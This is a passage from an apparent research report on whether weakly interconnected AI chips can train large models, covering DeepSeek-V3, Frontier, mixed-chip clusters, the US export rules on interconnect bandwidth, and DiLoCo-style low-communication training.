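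That left the traffic between experts, most of which crossed InfiniBand. DeepSeek (2024) puts the ratio of computing time to communication time at about 1:1, so GPUs that waited for every transfer would have been idle about half the time. The team tried to reduce this waiting in two ways.

DeepSeek first limited each token to experts on at most four nodes. Each of the eight nodes in a group holds 32 of a layer's 256 routed experts, so without the limit a token's eight experts could be on eight different nodes. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each node, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs within that node. The limit therefore at least halves the InfiniBand traffic of a token that would otherwise have gone to eight nodes. DeepSeek also sent the tokens out as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the outgoing traffic again, though the results still came back in 16 bits.

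The other measure was a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which feeds microbatches in from both ends of the pipeline. Each GPU then handles a forward pass for one microbatch and a backward pass for another, and can compute for one while it sends data for the other. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the communication between experts then takes place during computation. The drawback is that every GPU must hold two copies of its share of the weights.

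### What the workarounds cost

Communication hidden behind computation still uses part of the chip. The team set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors (15 per cent), the units that do a GPU's arithmetic, to move data between InfiniBand and NVLink. Zhao and colleagues report that the GPUs spent about two seconds of a 19.9-second training step waiting for other pipeline stages.

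DeepSeek calculates its utilization at 44 per cent, above the 38 to 41 per cent that Meta achieved for Llama 3 on H100s with full NVLink. The comparison is unfair to Meta because DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, which is theoretically twice as fast as 16-bit on its chips, but measured utilization against the 16-bit rating. Against the 8-bit rating, the figure would be about 22 per cent. A fair figure lies between the two because parts of the calculation stayed in higher precision.

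The slower NVLink probably caused little of the loss. DeepSeek could use about 160 GB/s of it in one direction, 3.2 times the speed of InfiniBand, so in the time a node takes to receive a token, NVLink can pass it on to an average of 3.2 experts. The model sent each token to eight experts on four nodes, an average of only two per node. DeepSeek estimates that the model could have used 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. NVLink therefore had spare capacity, and the bottleneck was InfiniBand, which runs at the same speed in many H100 clusters.

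The same arithmetic suggests that removing NVLink would have hurt training much more. Passing each token to two experts as fast as it arrives takes about 100 GB/s one way. A PCIe 5.0 slot carries 64 GB/s, and the network adapter's traffic has to go through PCIe as well. A developer could instead send each token over InfiniBand separately to each expert, but then it would cross InfiniBand up to eight times instead of four. Communication already takes as long as computation, so DualPipe could no longer fully overlap the two. Restricting each token to fewer nodes would reduce the traffic but might make the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that developers can work around a cut of more than half in NVLink's speed, but much weaker evidence about chips with no NVLink.

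Zhao and colleagues say the main problem lies at the boundary between the scale-up interconnect and the scale-out network. They want hardware makers to merge the two and add a dedicated communication processor, so that the GPU's arithmetic units don't have to handle communication.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that fast links speed up text generation, a separate benefit from carrying the traffic of ordinary training. They calculate that with DeepSeek-V3's experts spread over many GPUs, a 400-gigabit network limits generation to about 67 tokens per second for each user, while the NVLink in a GB200 rack could allow about 1,200. This matters for training because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers, and Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck there. Both numbers are theoretical, though, and they measure how quickly one answer appears.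 A developer who can run many answers side by side may care more about the cluster's total output, which would differ less between the two networks.

DeepSeek's run took about 54 days and 2.66 million GPU hours, not counting earlier research and trial runs. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of 250 billion operations per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over two thousand. The supply of chips therefore limited the cluster's size before the links did.

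### Frontier

Frontier, a US supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is a larger test of slow links. According to *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024), it has 9,408 nodes with four AMD MI250X GPUs each. Each MI250X contains two dies that software treats as separate GPUs, so the machine has 75,264 GPUs by that count. Its rated arithmetic speed equals that of about 14,600 H100s.

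*Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of links in the Frontier supercomputer. The two dies in a package exchange data at 200 GB/s, dies in different packages exchange it at 50 or 100 GB/s, and the whole node has 100 GB/s to the outside, half as much as a DGX-A100. The paper also describes NVLink on the A100 as about three times as fast as the links inside a package. The real gap is probably smaller, because the Frontier figures appear to count one direction and NVIDIA's 600 GB/s for NVLink counts both.

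These chips fall within Shavit's definition, yet developers have had trouble using them at full speed. The table sets Frontier beside the other systems.

| System | Model trained | Number of chips | Share of rated 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s with full NVLink | 1 trillion weights | 3,072 | 52% |
| A100s with full NVLink | 175 billion weights | 12,288 | 55% |
| Fire-Flyer 2 | 13 billion weights | 512 | 42% (estimated from step times) |
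| H800s | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 44% (mostly 8-bit arithmetic) |
| Frontier | 1 trillion weights | 1,024 | 32% |
| Frontier | 320 billion weights | 32,768 dies | 22% |

The Frontier rows, like those for the A100s with full NVLink, come from *Democratizing AI* and are benchmarks of training speed, not finished models. In them, Frontier achieves about half the utilization of the NVLink systems, but much of the difference is due to something other than the chip-to-chip links. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) measured how fast one Frontier die could do a single matrix multiplication, with no other chip involved, and got at most 125 trillion operations per second, about a third below the nominal 192 trillion.

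They then trained a language model to completion on 4,096 dies, which they believed was the most devices anyone had used for a finished run on an AMD cluster. Each die sustained 52 to 64 trillion operations per second, which was 27 to 33 per cent of its nominal speed and 42 to 51 per cent of the speed it could reach alone. They had to write their own data-parallel software to work around a fault in AMD's interconnect. The run was small by frontier standards. It ran in 21 segments of up to 12 hours each, so it used at most about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, a fifteenth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

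Efficiency figures that compare a machine only with itself can hide these losses. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports 100 per cent "weak scaling" for models of 175 billion and one trillion weights on thousands of GPUs, meaning that speed per GPU held steady as both the cluster and the batch grew. Yet the trillion-weight model ran at 32 per cent of the rated speed. With a fixed batch, scaling efficiency fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 87 per cent for the larger. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* recommends large batches on Frontier because its network is limited compared with those of systems built for AI.

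Better software recovered some of the lost speed. Xu and colleagues started from fully sharded data parallelism, which on Frontier sends most of its traffic over the slowest links. They kept each copy of the weights within one package and each set of gradients within one node, and spread only the optimizer's records across the whole cluster. They also compressed the weights to 8 bits and the gradients to 4 before sending them. Training a 20-billion-weight model on 384 dies this way was 2.4 times as fast as with the standard method and 1.7 times as fast as with an existing improvement on it.

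The method's drawback is its memory use. Each die holds 1.5 bytes for every weight in the model and 0.25 bytes for its gradient, however many dies the cluster has. At 36 billion weights, which Xu and colleagues give as their approximate limit, this takes up 63 of a die's 64 GB. They tested compression on only 14 billion tokens, and the model learned about as well as with the standard method. They report no utilization figure, so it is unclear how close the improved version came to the chip's maximum speed.

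If all of Frontier trained at 22 per cent utilization, its 14,600 H100-equivalents would do as much training as about 8,000 H100s running at Meta's 40 per cent. Counting Frontier in full would overstate its value for training by about 6,600 H100-equivalents, or 80 per cent. Leaving it out would be a slightly larger error, of about 8,000.

### Mixing chips in one cluster

An owner of weakly linked chips can use them alongside other chips. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, combined four types of chip from different makers, identified only as A, B, C and D, to train a model with 100 billion weights. They note that some servers of this kind lack fast internal links or only partly implement them.

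The system gives each type of chip its own pipeline stages. The heavy traffic of tensor and data parallelism stays among chips of the same type, and only activations and their gradients pass from one type to another. Chips with more memory take the early stages, which hold more microbatches at once, and faster chips get more layers. A search program finds a good division of the work in seconds.

The researchers ran 256 chips of each type separately and added up their speeds, then ran all 1,024 together. The mixed cluster reached 104 per cent of that total with a batch of 8 million tokens, four times what each group had used alone. With a batch of 2 million tokens, it reached 77 per cent. The larger batch is the more favourable test because each chip has as much work per step as in the separate runs, but a developer near the critical batch size couldn't rely on that result.

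A result above 100 per cent is possible because the chips have different strengths. A type with too little memory has to recalculate activations or split its layers more finely when it trains the whole model. In the mixed cluster, another type can handle the stages that need the most memory.

To test the effect of a slow connection between chip types, the researchers used 1,408 chips of types A and B and replaced direct transfers between chips with a route through the host processors and ordinary internet protocols. The training step took only 10 per cent longer, although this route had about ten times the delay on average in separate tests. The step took 26 per cent longer when they instead divided the pipeline evenly, ignoring the differences between the chips.

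H2 also shows how much a chip's rated speed can overstate its training speed. Chip D has the highest rated speed of the four, at 1.5 to 2 times that of an A100. When training the 100-billion-weight model, it processed 99.5 tokens per second, while chip A, which is slower than an A100, processed 136.9. Chip D therefore reached only about 10 to 13 per cent of its rated speed. Tang and colleagues attribute this to both its 32 GB of memory and communication bottlenecks, and the two effects can't be separated.

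All of these are measurements of speed. The researchers compared each chip's training results with an A100's, but on a smaller model and for only 300 steps. Nobody finished training a large model on the mixed cluster. At the best speed measured, 1,024 chips of this kind would need about four years to process as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

### How well the old results carry over

Since DeepSeek's engineers chose PCIe, it has fallen further behind NVLink. An A100's NVLink carried about nine times as much data as a PCIe 4.0 slot. In a GB200 rack, NVLink carries fourteen times as much as a PCIe 5.0 slot and connects 72 GPUs instead of eight. GPU arithmetic speed has grown even faster. A Rubin GPU does nearly thirteen times as much arithmetic as an A100, so without NVLink it would need a slot nearly thirteen times as fast to be as well connected, relative to its speed, as the cards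 in Fire-Flyer 2. We should therefore not expect such a chip to reach 80 per cent.

The cards that a rule based on fast links would exclude are less extreme. An L40S does 362 trillion operations per second and a PCIe A100 without its bridge does 312 trillion, and both connect through a PCIe 4.0 slot. The L40S has slightly more memory, but that memory is slower. Fire-Flyer 2 in its original form therefore closely resembles a large L40S cluster. Its results with LLaMA-13B, where no layers had to be split, are probably a fair guide to what several hundred L40S cards could do with a model of that size. They provide little evidence about a model with hundreds of billions of weights, which would need many more pipeline stages or splits within layers.

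Training over weak links also takes skilled engineers. Several dozen in-house developers wrote the software for Fire-Flyer 2, which An and colleagues say cost a fraction of what the servers did. DeepSeek has since open-sourced its scheduling platform and its software for expert parallelism, so the next developer has less to write. But some of the work is specific to particular hardware. DeepSeek wrote low-level instructions for NVIDIA's GPUs, and Xu and colleagues put considerable effort into moving existing software to AMD's.

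DeepSeek-V3, the largest finished run among these cases, used about 3% of the 1.27 × 10^26 operations in Shavit's projection. Its chips still had NVLink, at 400 GB/s. The run shows that a useful large model can be trained without the fastest links available, but not whether cards with no NVLink could train a frontier model in 2026.

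## Why did US export rules adopt an interconnect limit and then drop it?

DeepSeek's H800s had slower NVLink because of an export rule. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It defined those chips partly by how fast they could send data to other chips. A year later, it dropped that part of the definition. This is the best test so far of whether a regulator can use chip-to-chip bandwidth to decide which chips matter.

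### The 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to have a licence to send China a chip with both a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s and a processing score of at least 4,800.

The processing score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The bureau later refined the definition and renamed the score total processing performance (TPP), the name used here for both versions.

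The transfer rate is the total speed, in both directions, of all a chip's connections except those to its memory, so it includes PCIe as well as NVLink. A PCIe 5.0 slot adds 128 GB/s, so a chip with one had to keep its NVLink below 472 GB/s to stay under the 600 GB/s limit. The bureau used the highest speeds in the maker's manual or brochure, and the limit also applied to any chip that an owner could program to reach 600 GB/s.

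The A100 only just met these conditions. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, and its NVLink carries exactly 600 GB/s. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, said the bureau had kept the restrictions narrow to limit the effect on trade. She said they covered only chips that were very fast and could also send information to other chips very rapidly. *Where the Chips Fall*, an account of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the rule was based on the assumption that AI capability comes from powerful chips and the ability to network large numbers of them. If so, a chip with only one of the two properties was fairly safe to sell.

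Requiring both conditions kept gaming cards out of the rule. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4,800, but its interconnect bandwidth is far below 600 GB/s. Shavit's definition also excludes this card.

The bureau joined the conditions differently for a lower tier of chips. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a chip fell into that tier if it did 8 trillion operations per second or had a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. Fast links alone were therefore enough. But this tier mattered only for exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and not for ordinary sales to China.

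Both conditions applied to the chip itself, regardless of where it was installed. An exporter needed a licence to send a single A100 to China, even for a desktop computer. The 2022 rule covered clusters separately, by restricting items destined for Chinese supercomputers.

### Slower links, same arithmetic

NVIDIA responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They did 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, but their NVLink ran at 400 GB/s. (CSIS gives 300 GB/s for the H800, but DeepSeek's engineers, who trained on it, report 400.)

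Because the rule required both conditions, it did not limit how much arithmetic a chip with slower links could do. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, and NVIDIA could still sell it without a licence. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie et al., 2023), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, says such chips performed nearly identically to the originals in real AI work. It reports that NVIDIA had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China by October 2023.

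According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, Intel also released a cut-down version of its Gaudi2 chip within months of the rule, and AMD was considering variants of its MI250 and MI300.

In the earlier example of splitting Llama 3's layers among eight chips, an H800 would do about 9 per cent less training than an H100. An H100's output in that example would fall by half only if its links were as slow as a PCIe 4.0 slot, at 64 GB/s. The 2022 limit was more than nine times that speed.

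The limit was also too high to hinder mixture-of-experts models much. The H800's NVLink was still about twice as fast as DeepSeek-V3 needed.

The bureau could have lowered the limit instead of dropping it. At 200 GB/s, for example, a chip with a PCIe 5.0 slot would have had only 72 GB/s left for NVLink, which would have seriously hampered some kinds of training. But the limit couldn't have gone much lower, because at 128 GB/s it would have covered every chip with that slot, even those without a scale-up interconnect. Each new generation of PCIe would have raised the lowest workable limit.

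CSIS separately argues that the limit was easy to game. It says makers could understate a chip's link speed, or sell chips with configurable speeds that a customer could raise later. Understating the speed is more plausible, since the bureau relied on makers' published figures. Configurable speeds should not have worked, because the limit applied to any speed an owner could program. But NVIDIA needed neither method, because a chip that openly complied with the limit was still very good for training.

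### The 2023 revision

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" from the test. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is slightly confusing on this point. The bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the thresholds it describes in the same document don't include one.

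The bureau said it dropped the limit because some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. It did not name the A800 or H800 in that passage, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links them to the change, noting that the bureau removed the parameter around which NVIDIA had designed its chips for China. The bureau gave no benchmark to support its claim. Better evidence came more than a year later, when DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s.

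Dropping the interconnect condition was enough to catch the A800 and H800, since both have a TPP above 4,800. But the bureau also worried that Chinese buyers would buy smaller chips in larger numbers. It could have lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600, but CSET points out that this would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards, which the government didn't want to control.

The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. This area includes only silicon made with newer kinds of transistor, typically at 16 nanometres or below, and excludes separate memory. Rhodium Group gives the A100's area as 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 divided by 826, or 6.04. The bureau set its strictest density threshold just below that, at 5.92.

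If a maker cut the A100's design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so the rule would cover it. Mounting several small chips on one circuit board wouldn't evade the rule either, because exporters have to calculate both measures for the whole board.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule set these thresholds:

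| TPP | Performance density | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required, usually refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which may require a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which may require a licence |

Exporters of other chips, such as gaming cards, had to notify the bureau only if the TPP was 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090, which the 2022 test did not cover, was in this group.

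In 2022, the bureau assumed that slower links would be enough to stop buyers from combining chips, but in 2023 it assumed that buyers could combine large numbers of lesser chips, and it tried to restrict any chip efficient enough to make this worthwhile. Density doesn't measure how well chips would communicate. CSET describes it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs tend to use less energy and make training cheaper.

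Links kept a small role in the new rule. According to CSET, a feature such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections is one sign that a maker designed a chip for data centres. A fast link could therefore help show a chip's purpose, but exporters no longer had to measure its speed.

### Cards without NVLink

The 2023 rule also covered the L40S, which has no NVLink. Its TPP of about 5,800 exceeded the 2022 rule's arithmetic threshold, but that rule didn't cover it because its 64 GB/s PCIe connection was far below the interconnect limit. TrendForce's *Unleashing the Practical Impacts of U.S. Semiconductor Export Policies on China* (2023) lists it with the A800 and H800 as newly controlled. According to Patel and colleagues, many suppliers in Taiwan had expected NVIDIA to sell the L40S in China once the US government banned the other two.

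Dropping the interconnect limit did not amount to an official finding that weakly linked chips can train frontier models. The bureau said that a sufficiently well-resourced buyer could use even the less powerful chips in its notification tiers to train large AI systems. But it made no specific claim about the L40S, which fell into the strictest tier only because of its arithmetic performance.

Patel and colleagues thought the card sold to naive buyers who expected it to perform like an A100 because of its headline arithmetic speed. They were also surprised that the density of the L4, a much less powerful NVIDIA card, brought it under the rule. If they are right, TPP overstates what these cards can do.

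The bureau also had reasons to restrict the L40S that don't apply to counting compute for frontier training. It was concerned with running AI models as well as training them, and a card with poor links can run many models well. It also had reason to lean towards restriction, because it can't easily get cards back after permitting their sale, whereas banning a card that turns out to be useless for training loses NVIDIA some sales. Someone calculating a coverage share has no such reason to lean towards inclusion.

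The ban on the L40S is therefore weak evidence that the chip should count in full. The ban does show that an agency with a strong interest in limiting China's AI training would no longer rely on slow chip-to-chip links to make a powerful chip safe to sell.

### The H20 and the return of bandwidth

After the 2023 revision, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo criticised NVIDIA for designing around the rules. According to CSIS, she warned that if a chip was redesigned to get under a threshold, she would control it "the very next day". Patel and colleagues predicted that NVIDIA could not make another high-performance chip for China, because the density rule would force it back to something like the V100 of 2017.

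But the thresholds left a gap for chips with a TPP just below 2,400. They can stay under every density threshold with 750 square millimetres of logic silicon, which fits on a single large chip. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 would need almost 3,000 square millimetres, more than three times as much as an A100 has.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, fitted into that gap. NVIDIA rated it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. Its silicon measured roughly 814 square millimetres, about the same as the H100's, so its density was about 2.9. NVIDIA could therefore sell it without even filing a notification.

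The 2022 rule did not limit arithmetic speed on chips with slower links, so NVIDIA sold fast chips with slower links. The 2023 rule set no limit on interconnect speed, and NVIDIA gave the H20, a chip with slower arithmetic, the full 900 GB/s of NVLink.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s, both directions) | 2022 rule, sales to China | 2023 rule, sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
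| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| L40S | About 5,800 | 64 | Free | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | Above 4,800 | 64 | Free | Notification |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free until April 2025 |

(The H20 came out after the 2022 test had lapsed, so its entry in that column is hypothetical.)

The H20 shows why link speed can't be the only test. It has the same NVLink bandwidth as the H100, but it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic speed. It therefore has by far the most link bandwidth for its arithmetic speed of any chip in the table, about 6,000 GB/s per H100-equivalent. It belongs in a count of cluster-capable chips, but as only 0.15 of an H100-equivalent.

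The H20 also had high memory bandwidth, at about 4,000 GB/s, more than the original H100's. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and it often limits how quickly the chip can generate text. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule set a threshold for it.

In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed in a securities filing that the US government required a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to NVIDIA, the government was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

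Interconnect speed was therefore a criterion again in 2025, but now fast links could bring a chip under control even if its arithmetic speed was modest. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed both fast arithmetic and fast links to be controlled, so slow links could exempt it. The government imposed the 2025 requirement by notifying NVIDIA directly and did not publish a general threshold that other makers could design around, although the H20's specifications were public.

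In January 2026, the bureau relaxed its policy and changed its metrics again. It began reviewing licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, subject to other conditions. NVIDIA's H200 met both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The policy had no interconnect limit, so a chip with the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink could qualify.

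In a little over three years, the government used link speed to narrow its export controls, dropped it, used it again to widen the controls, and then left it out of a new policy. These changes partly reflect shifting views about trade with China, so they don't amount to a technical judgment about links.

### What a cut-off does to a count

A sharp cut-off encourages makers to sell products just below it. The A800 and H800 were designed to stay under the interconnect limit, and the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, stayed under the TPP threshold of 2,400. Defining cluster-capable chips by a precise minimum link speed could create the same incentive.

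If a researcher leaves chips below 600 GB/s out of an estimate of the world's AI compute, NVIDIA has no reason to redesign its products, because an estimate doesn't restrict sales. But if a treaty exempted those chips from registration or inspection, buyers who wanted to avoid oversight would have a reason to prefer them, and chipmakers would have a reason to supply them.

The strength of that incentive would depend on the cut-off. Getting under the 2022 limit reduced the H800's training speed by about 9 per cent in the example above, a loss many buyers would accept. To qualify as a chip with no scale-up interconnect, an H100 would have to do without NVLink and rely on its PCIe 5.0 slot, which would cut its output by nearly a third in the same example. The loss would probably be larger for a mixture-of-experts model. An exemption limited to chips without fast links would therefore be harder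 to exploit than one for chips with slightly slower links.

It would still need to cover speeds that an owner could program, as the 2022 rule did. Otherwise, a maker could sell a chip with its NVLink disabled, or with a port but no bridge, and the buyer could restore the connection, much as the Fire-Flyer 2 team later added bridges to its A100 cards.

A cut-off can also distort a count that gives chip makers no incentive to change their products, if another rule has already changed what they sell. If a researcher used the 600 GB/s limit to define cluster-capable chips, the count would omit every A800 and H800, including the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3. Assuming "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, the count would omit at least 63,000 H100-equivalents, even if all the chips were A800s, the slower of the two.

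Researchers can deal with an imperfect cut-off more easily than regulators can. The bureau has to choose and publish a single cut-off because exporters need to know whether a chip requires a licence. A researcher can calculate the coverage share with several cut-offs and see whether the answer changes much. If a product like the H800 exposes a flaw in the definition, the researcher can also correct earlier figures, whereas the bureau's 2023 revision did nothing about the chips NVIDIA had already delivered.

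## How can separate small clusters train one model over slow connections?

Training across several small clusters in different cities is harder than training on DeepSeek's cluster, because the connections between sites are much slower than InfiniBand. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts a typical household's upload speed at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Each GPU in DeepSeek's cluster had a network adapter more than 6,000 times as fast.

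Ordinary data parallelism is impractical at that speed because the replicas average their gradients after every step. Developers can instead let the replicas train separately for long stretches before combining their progress. If this works well, small clusters in separate buildings can together do the work of a large one, which makes it harder to justify leaving them out of a count.

### DiLoCo

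*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced the best-known method of this kind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication" training.

All the replicas start a round with the same weights, θ. Each one trains on its own share of the data for H inner steps, using an ordinary optimizer and sending nothing to the others. Replica m then has weights θₘ, which it subtracts from the starting weights to get Δₘ = θ − θₘ. The replicas average these differences into a single Δ. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, uses Δ in place of a gradient to update θ, and every replica starts the next round with the updated weights.

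If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the average of the replicas' weights. DiLoCo uses a form of momentum instead. It keeps a running total of past differences, v, so that the weights move further in directions that recur from round to round:

v ← βv + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv)

Here β sets how slowly old differences fade and α sets the size of the update. The momentum is important. When Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, removed it from a 512-million-weight run, the loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.)

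In their 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues trained eight replicas of a model with 150 million weights, and each replica took 500 inner steps per round. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), while data parallelism with the same data and compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often.

That comparison slightly overstates how well DiLoCo did. The data-parallel run used a batch eight times the normal size, which evidently used the data less efficiently, because the same amount of computing in normal batches reached a perplexity of 14.72, though it took eight times as long. DiLoCo's replicas also started from a model that had already been trained normally for 24,000 steps, but starting from scratch raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

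Longer rounds save more communication but produce a slightly worse model. Going from 50 inner steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent.

### Sending less and waiting less

DiLoCo reduces average traffic but not peak traffic. At the end of a round, every replica sends a number for every weight in the model, and the chips sit idle until the exchange finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduces three changes to deal with this.

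One method splits the model into fragments of three layers and exchanges them at different times. With two fragments and 100 inner steps between exchanges of each, for example, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The replicas therefore send only a small part of the model over the network at once.

The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the shared version arrives, each replica blends it with its own, newer weights. A delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent in a 500-million-weight model. The third change was quantization, which means sending each number with fewer bits. The replicas sent 4 bits per weight but summed them in 32-bit precision.

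With all three changes, two replicas trained a one-billion-weight model on 250 billion tokens and exchanged 11 terabytes. Data parallelism reached the same loss, 2.45, but exchanged 4,418 terabytes. The researchers estimate that a connection of one gigabit per second would stretch the data-parallel run from 6.75 hours to 1,097, and the streaming run only to 8.75. Two replicas is the easiest case, though, and these results don't show the penalty for adding more.

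Replicas can also shrink their messages through sparsification, sending only some of the values, usually the largest. Douillard and colleagues found that this did more damage than lowering the precision. Sarfi and colleagues got better results with SparseLoCo, which adds error feedback. Each replica keeps a buffer of what it has not yet sent. After a round, it adds its new differences to the buffer, sends the largest entries and subtracts them from the buffer. The remaining entries fade slowly, but later differences may make them large enough to send. SparseLoCo also uses the buffer in place of the outer momentum.

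In a test with eight replicas and 15 inner steps, each replica sent about 3 per cent of the values at 2 bits each:

| Method | Loss | Size of one update | Number of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 |

The large saving in the second-last row comes from a model with only 512 million weights, and the largest that Sarfi and colleagues tried had 2 billion. The saving also depends on how the replicas exchange their updates. In an ordinary all-reduce, the traffic per replica hardly grows as more replicas join. In the ring arrangement that Sarfi and colleagues analysed for SparseLoCo, each replica's update has to travel to all the others separately, so the traffic per replica grows with the number of replicas. With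 eight replicas in a ring, SparseLoCo sends about a seventh as much as 8-bit DiLoCo instead of a thirtieth, and with about 60 the advantage would disappear. A central server that collects the updates could avoid much of this extra traffic.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all the replicas to keep pace, so one broken machine can delay all of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes that requirement. Its replicas, called learners, send fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits for a minimum number of learners (one in most tests), then waits a short time for others. It averages whatever has arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends the result back. A learner that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

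The team trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with eight learners. They used a few thousand chips at most, but simulated the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer if each failed about once a year. The learners spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for data parallelism, and the two methods produced models that did about equally well on text benchmarks (averages of 69.8 and 69.7).

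Two smaller tests by the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, both on models with 2 billion weights, are more relevant to someone who wants to pool small clusters. One combined learners on two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds, and matched the quality of a run in which every learner waited for the slowest. The other started with four learners and grew to as many as sixteen when spare chips were available, which cut training time by 38 per cent without harming benchmark scores. An owner could therefore use mismatched chips that are free only part of the time.

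### A worked example

Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-V3, which it counts as having 671 billion weights, to show how much slow connections can delay training. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 steps. With plain data parallelism, each replica would have to upload and download a 32-bit number for every weight at every step. At 60 Mbps, each step's transfers would take about 8 days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

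With 500 inner steps per round, the replicas need only 470 exchanges, and 4-bit numbers cut each exchange from 8 days to about 25 hours. Together, these changes bring the communication time down to about 1.3 years. Nobody has shown that both changes work in a model this large. The 2023 tests of 500 inner steps used models with at most 400 million weights, and the main tests of 4-bit updates used 100 inner steps on a model with a billion weights.

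Overlapping the exchanges with training would save some of the 1.3 years they take, but not most of it. DeepSeek's cluster did 500 steps in under three hours, so replicas with the same combined speed would still spend most of each 25-hour exchange waiting. To avoid waiting entirely, each replica would need a connection of about 540 Mbps.

Few homes can upload that fast, and a home couldn't hold a replica anyway. One replica needs about 10.7 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per weight (two for the weight, two for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's records). That would fill 134 H100s or 224 L40S cards, not counting activations.

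DiLoCo needs more memory because each replica also stores the weights from the start of the round and the outer optimizer's running total. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at two-thirds, not counting gradients. Streaming avoids most of this increase, since the chips need the extra values for only one fragment at a time and the host's memory can hold the rest. For a model with 100 billion weights, the chips need about 2 per cent more memory with streaming.

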